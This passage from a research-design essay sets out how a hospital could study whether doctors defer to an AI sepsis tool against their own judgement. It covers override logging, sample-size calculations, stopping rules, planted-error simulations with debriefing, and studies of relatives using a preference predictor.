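| Vasopressor | Vasopressor | Persuasion, or failure to check |
| Fluid | Vasopressor | Deference against own judgement |
| Fluid | Fluid | Override |
| Vasopressor | Fluid | Persuaded, but unwilling to abandon the first plan |

The planted errors and a record of which charts the doctor opened help show whether the doctor was persuaded or failed to check. A question about expected harm identifies cases where the two options seemed almost equally good.

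Researchers randomly assign each doctor to one of two groups. In one, doctors can override the AI with a click, and nobody records who did. In the other, the software logs each override under the doctor's name and prompts for a written reason, and a senior doctor reads the log. All the doctors get the same cases and AI advice, so if those in the logged group follow the advice more often, that would be evidence that the logging policy creates pressure.

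The main comparison should include every case in which the doctor's first judgement differed from the AI's. Logging could make some doctors change their minds and others less willing to admit that they still disagree. If the researchers counted only the disagreements that remained after doctors saw the advice, they might be comparing different kinds of cases in the two groups.

This comparison doesn't show whether doctors fear the log or dislike writing reasons. Four groups would separate these explanations: no log and no reason, a log only, a reason only, and both. A small fifth group should skip the first judgement, to check whether giving one affects the results.

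In the pilot, the two wards use the tool on real patients for 30 days, or about 600 decisions. Shortly after each order, an outside research team sends the doctor the private-belief question by phone. The team has to ask about orders that match the AI as well as overrides, since a doctor may follow the AI while disagreeing with it. Staff complete a short pressure scale about the existing sepsis protocol before the pilot and about the tool at the end. The team also interviews about 15 doctors and nurses, including some who never overrode the tool. It invites people who gave different answers, so that an invitation doesn't reveal what someone answered.

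The override log should also record what the hospital required doctors to do after each recommendation. Vasey and colleagues accept that researchers may modify a tool during an early study if they make the change safely and report it. If the interviews show that doctors defer to avoid a long form, the hospital can shorten the form and measure again.

**Expansion.** The researchers randomly assign more wards to use the tool with compulsory reasons for overrides, use it without them, or run it silently. Comparing the two groups of wards that can see the tool shows whether requiring reasons affects deference in real care. The silent wards provide a comparison without the tool, as in Kenya. The researchers should randomise whole wards because doctors on the same ward discuss the tool and copy each other's habits.

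### How many clinicians the study needs

Suppose the researchers want the simulation to detect a rise in deference against own judgement from 5% of disagreement cases without logging to 15% with it. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and want an 80% chance of finding this one if it does. The standard formula is:

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)²

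The result is 137.2, so each group needs 138 cases if every case is independent. But ten cases from one doctor carry less information than one case from each of ten doctors, because some people defer repeatedly and others never do. The researchers correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (cases per clinician − 1) × within-clinician correlation

With ten disagreement cases per clinician and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. Multiplying 137.2 by 2.8 gives about 385 cases per group, which requires 39 clinicians per group, or 78 in all. The correlation is a guess, and the required sample size depends heavily on it.

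| Difference to detect | Disagreement cases per clinician | Correlation | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% against 15% | 10 | 0.1 | 27 |
| 5% against 15% | 10 | 0.2 | 39 |
| 5% against 15% | 10 | 0.4 | 64 |
| 5% against 15% | 5 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 5% against 15% | 20 | 0.2 | 33 |
| 5% against 10% | 10 | 0.2 | 121 |

Doubling the cases from 10 to 20 reduces the number of clinicians needed by only six per group and would exhaust the participants. Detecting a smaller difference requires far more clinicians. The researchers should also recruit a few extra clinicians in case some drop out or agree with the AI more often than expected.

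Researchers have already run simulations much larger than this. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, collected treatment plans from 250 physicians at 98 institutions in China. Each physician worked through three cases without help, three with reference material and three with an AI system. The study scored how fully the plans covered what each patient needed, but did not measure deference. Having each physician work under every condition reduces the number of participants needed. It would be risky in a study of logging, because doctors who have seen their overrides logged in one case may not believe that logging has stopped in the next.

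The expansion needs a separate sample size calculation. If each ward provides 20 disagreement cases and the correlation within wards is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and detecting the same difference takes 14 wards for each override policy. The two policies therefore need 28 wards, in addition to the silent wards. Few hospitals have that many intensive care wards, so several would have to take part. One hospital could still run the first three stages and share its results.

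The simulated cases contain far more disagreement between doctors and the tool than ordinary work does. In the silent trial, the two differed on 20% of decisions. If doctors followed the tool against their own judgement in 15% of such disagreements, they would do so in 3% of all decisions, or about four a week across the two wards.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The hospital should decide before each stage which results would stop or change the project. For example, it could agree before the simulation to start the pilot without named override logs if the logs raise deference by ten percentage points or more in the simulation. A committee with no financial or professional stake in the tool should set the limits and see the results first.

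In the pilot, the committee could review the cases where doctors still disagree with the advice after seeing it. If doctors initially disagree in 20% of 600 decisions and half of those disagreements remain, there will be about 60 such cases. Suppose the rule is to pause the pilot if doctors followed the advice despite disagreeing in seven or more of them. The table shows how often the pilot would pause if the cases were independent.

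| True share of remaining disagreements in which doctors give way | Chance that the pilot pauses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 15% | 82% |

The rule would rarely interrupt a pilot with little deference and would usually detect a deference rate of 15%, but it could easily miss a rate of 10%. Its real performance would be somewhat worse because each doctor provides several cases. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the simulation, which counted all first disagreements, including those that the advice resolved.

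The committee also needs a rule for serious cases, because a count gives equal weight to every case. It could review any case in which a doctor followed a recommendation while privately expecting it to cause serious harm. The researchers have promised confidentiality, but they would then know that a doctor thinks a patient is getting dangerous treatment. The phone question should therefore include a prompt for any doctor who gives that answer to reconsider the order or call a senior colleague at once. The prompt may reduce the deference the researchers are trying to measure, but protecting the patient matters more. The consent form should explain when the researchers will break confidentiality.

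The committee should also set a limit on how often clinicians ignore good advice, which was the more common problem in the Kenyan trial. Otherwise, a hospital might reduce pressure by persuading staff that they can disregard the tool. If pressure is too high because the written reasons cause deference, the hospital can drop those reasons and keep the tool.

### Planting errors and debriefing participants

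Deliberately incorrect AI advice should be tested in the simulation. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, argue that testing automation bias in real care would be neither feasible nor ethical. They gave 34 senior medical students nine written cases with chest X-rays. Three cases came with correct advice, three with plausible but incorrect advice and three with none. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and presented it as an AI's, as in the Shared CAIRE consultations.

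Lyell and colleagues told the students beforehand that the system had occasionally been wrong and that they should always double-check it. The students' accuracy was still only 49% with incorrect advice, compared with 60% with no advice and 81% with correct advice. The warning makes the deception milder, and the result suggests that warning participants need not ruin the experiment. The warning may have made the students more careful, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison.

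The students also gave a provisional diagnosis before they saw the X-ray and the advice, which appeared together, so either could have led them to change it. In the sepsis simulation, doctors should therefore see everything except the AI's advice before they record a first judgement.

Lyell and colleagues debriefed the students afterwards. In the sepsis simulation, a debriefing should identify each planted error and explain the right treatment, so that nobody returns to the ward believing one of the errors. Participants should be able to withdraw their data, and their employer should not see individual results. If researchers tell doctors that their own head of department will read their overrides, they are either lying to the doctors or putting the doctors' careers at risk. They could instead have a senior doctor from another hospital actually read the overrides, though this would probably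 exert less pressure.

Doctors who take part in the simulation should not be the main participants in the pilot, because they would know that the researchers had planted errors before and might suspect that the real tool contains more.

### Measuring pressure without creating it

Doctors who know that researchers are studying their decisions may check the AI's advice more carefully, or may follow it more often because someone is watching. To estimate the effect of being studied, the researchers could send the private-belief question to a random half of the doctors on the pilot wards. If those doctors ordered the AI's option less often than the others, the question probably changed their behaviour. But doctors talk to each other, so the effect may spread to those who were not asked.

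The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. "Did you feel pressured to follow the AI?" reveals what the researchers expect to find, and may make an ordinary recommendation feel like an order. It is better to ask doctors first what influenced the decision, and then to list several possible influences, including colleagues, guidelines, the family and the AI. Doctors can then say whether each one made their own choice easier or harder to carry out. These questions also detect pressure to reject the AI.

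The pressure scale should come at the end of the simulation, because doctors who have just rated their freedom to disagree with the tool may disagree more often in the next case. In the pilot, the researchers should ask only a few questions, and managers should not score the answers. Ranking clinicians by their responses, as managers did in Kenya, would add to the pressure the study is trying to measure.

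### When relatives decide

Earp and colleagues want to test a preference predictor in small controlled studies. Those studies could keep the same stages but would need a different design, because relatives don't enter orders and have no override log. The researchers would record what a relative privately believes the patient would have chosen and what the relative then tells the medical team.

In the simulation, researchers could recruit people who can still speak for themselves, each with a relative. The person answers questions about hypothetical treatments, and the relative tries to predict the answers before and after seeing the tool's prediction. The tool will make some mistakes, so the researchers don't need to invent a false account of what the person wants. Afterwards, if the person agrees, the relative can learn the real answers.

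Relatives can cope with fewer cases than clinicians, because each case asks them to imagine losing someone. If the tool and the relatives are as accurate as in the earlier example, they would disagree in about 43% of cases, so five scenarios would provide about two disagreements per relative. With the same correlation of 0.2, the design effect falls to 1.2, but each group needs 83 relatives instead of 39 clinicians.

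The researchers also should not randomise logging, but they could vary whether the doctor presents the prediction as one piece of evidence or as a "soft" default. Some families should be able to refuse the prediction, and the researchers should ask them privately how free they felt to do so. If several relatives decide together, the researchers should assign the whole family to one group but ask each member separately, because a daughter, for example, may be deferring to her brother.

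Family history can complicate the result. Earp and colleagues describe an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and may struggle to take over the parent's decisions. They hope a predictor would support such a person. But the child could also find its prediction almost impossible to contradict, particularly if it is written in the parent's style. Asking beforehand how the family made decisions would help researchers see which happens.

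The question also has to match what the tool predicts. Earp and colleagues want their tool to identify treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it out of a fear of needles. A son who says "he would have said no to the drip" may still agree with the tool about his father's values, so it would be a mistake to count his answer as disagreement and his acceptance of the drip as deference.

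Relatives facing a real decision need more protection than doctors do. Researchers should not interrupt a family at the bedside to ask about pressure to follow the tool. Asking relatives a short question in private soon after the decision and interviewing them some weeks later would be kinder, although grief and the patient's outcome may change what they remember. The study should offer support to relatives who later regret following the tool.

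### Once the tool is the standard of care

Pressure may grow after the pilot even if the tool and the hospital's policies stay the same. Colleagues come to expect doctors to use the tool, guidelines may endorse it, and a lawyer can ask why a doctor rejected advice that most hospitals follow. The wards that volunteer for a pilot may also have unusually supportive managers. A low rate of deference in the pilot is therefore weak evidence of how often clinicians in a hospital will defer five years later.

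The simulation can imitate some of these changes. The researchers could tell a random half of the doctors that the tool is still under evaluation and the other half that national guidelines recommend it. If the doctors told about the guidelines defer more against their own judgement, the hospital should expect pressure to increase with wider use. If there is no difference, the hospital still can't rule out an increase, because reading about a guideline is different from working for years among colleagues who follow it.

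After the expansion, the hospital could repeat the simulation every year with new staff and similar cases. It should also repeat the measurements whenever the tool is updated or managers change how they use override logs. During the pilot, the hospital could compare wards with and without the tool, but once the tool is the standard of care, withholding it may be unethical. Researchers could instead briefly delay the recommendation in non-urgent cases and ask for the doctor's plan first. That would also show whether doctors still form their own view. If they don't, a fall in how often they defer against their own judgement wouldn't be evidence that the pressure has eased.
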